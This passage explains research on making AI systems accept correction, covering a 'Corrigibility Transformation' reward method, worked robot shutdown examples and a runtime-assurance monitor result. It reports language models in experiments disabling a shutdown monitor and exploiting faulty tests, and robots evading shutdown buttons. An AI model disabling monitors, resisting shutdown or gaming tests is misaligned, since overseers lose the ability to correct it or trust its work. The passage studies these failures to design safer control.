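*Corrigibility Transformation*, first released in 2025, instead rewrites the machine's goal. It starts by letting the machine refuse any correction without penalty, which removes the reason to spend effort on preventing corrections in other ways. It then rewards each action as the original goal would if the machine refused corrections, even if the machine accepts them. Accepting and refusing would otherwise earn the same reward, so the method adds a small bonus for accepting. The machine receives this reward when it chooses an action and does not count later rewards, so it gains nothing by surviving.

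Suppose a robot's original goal gives it an expected reward of 9 for going directly to a target and refusing shutdown, 8 for first disabling the shutdown signal, and 5 for going directly and accepting shutdown. This goal favours refusing. The new goal gives 9 for the direct route and 8 for the detour to disable the signal, plus 0.1 on either route for accepting shutdown. The robot therefore goes directly to the target and accepts shutdown if the signal comes.

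The paper proves that the transformed goal makes the machine accept corrections, with no loss of performance until somebody requests one. The proof assumes that the original goal places no value on preserving itself, and that an action has the same effects regardless of the goal behind it. The transformation does not fix the sign error in Carey's robot, so the robot would still pursue the risky action, but it would stop when told. An extension discourages machines from building successors that resist correction, but it requires a list of the actions that would create such a successor.

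The paper also tested three language models on coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting faulty tests. The models had information that a monitor would shut them down if it detected them planning this. When they could disable the monitor, they did so 73 percent of the time. A prompt describing the transformed goal reduced this to 1 percent, but the models still exploited the tests about 92 percent of the time. Because only the prompt changed, the result may reflect how well these models follow instructions, and it does not show that training would have the same effect.

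### Keeping the machine within reach

An override is useless if the machine can avoid it, as the detours in Carey's games show. An override can even give the machine a reason to avoid it. In one grid-world experiment in *Corrigibility Transformation*, agents hard-coded to accept shutdown almost never behaved as intended. According to the paper, an agent that cannot refuse a shutdown signal has a reason to stop the signal from being sent.

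Engineers have a related problem with monitors, because a controller might try many commands and keep whichever one passes. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) notes that standard proofs usually consider only one command per decision. It proves a guarantee that also covers controllers that retry, select among their attempts and know the state of the plant. The guarantee does not help if the machine can act on the world without going through the monitor.

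Designers can answer the objection by combining a mechanism with an incentive. Carey already calls for a module that can override the rest of the machine and that the machine has a slight reason to keep. In the game with a profitable detour, if the robot expects one accidental shutdown in a thousand games, passing the button lowers its expected reward by about 0.03, and the detour adds 0.01. A bonus of 0.04 would therefore be enough to keep the robot within reach, where the override can work. If the robot came to expect shutdown in half of all games, however, the bonus would have to exceed 14, and the designers might not know this in advance.

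The transformed goal removes most of that uncertainty. Its rewards ignore what the robot would lose by being shut down, so a bonus just above 0.01 would be enough, however often the robot expected an order. The override would not interfere with this as long as the rewards were still calculated as though the robot could refuse. Without a bonus, the robot would take the detour to gain the 0.01. The paper therefore warns that disrupting the channel for corrections must always leave the machine at least slightly worse off.

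Combining the incentive with the override is safer than using either alone because different mistakes cause them to fail. The override still works if the incentive is wrong, and the incentive still discourages the robot from using a way around the override that the designers overlooked. If each failed in one case in a hundred and the failures were independent, both would fail in one case in 10,000. But the failures may well share a cause. If neither the robot nor its designers recognised that some action would let it escape its switch, the robot would receive no penalty for taking that action and the designers would not have blocked it.
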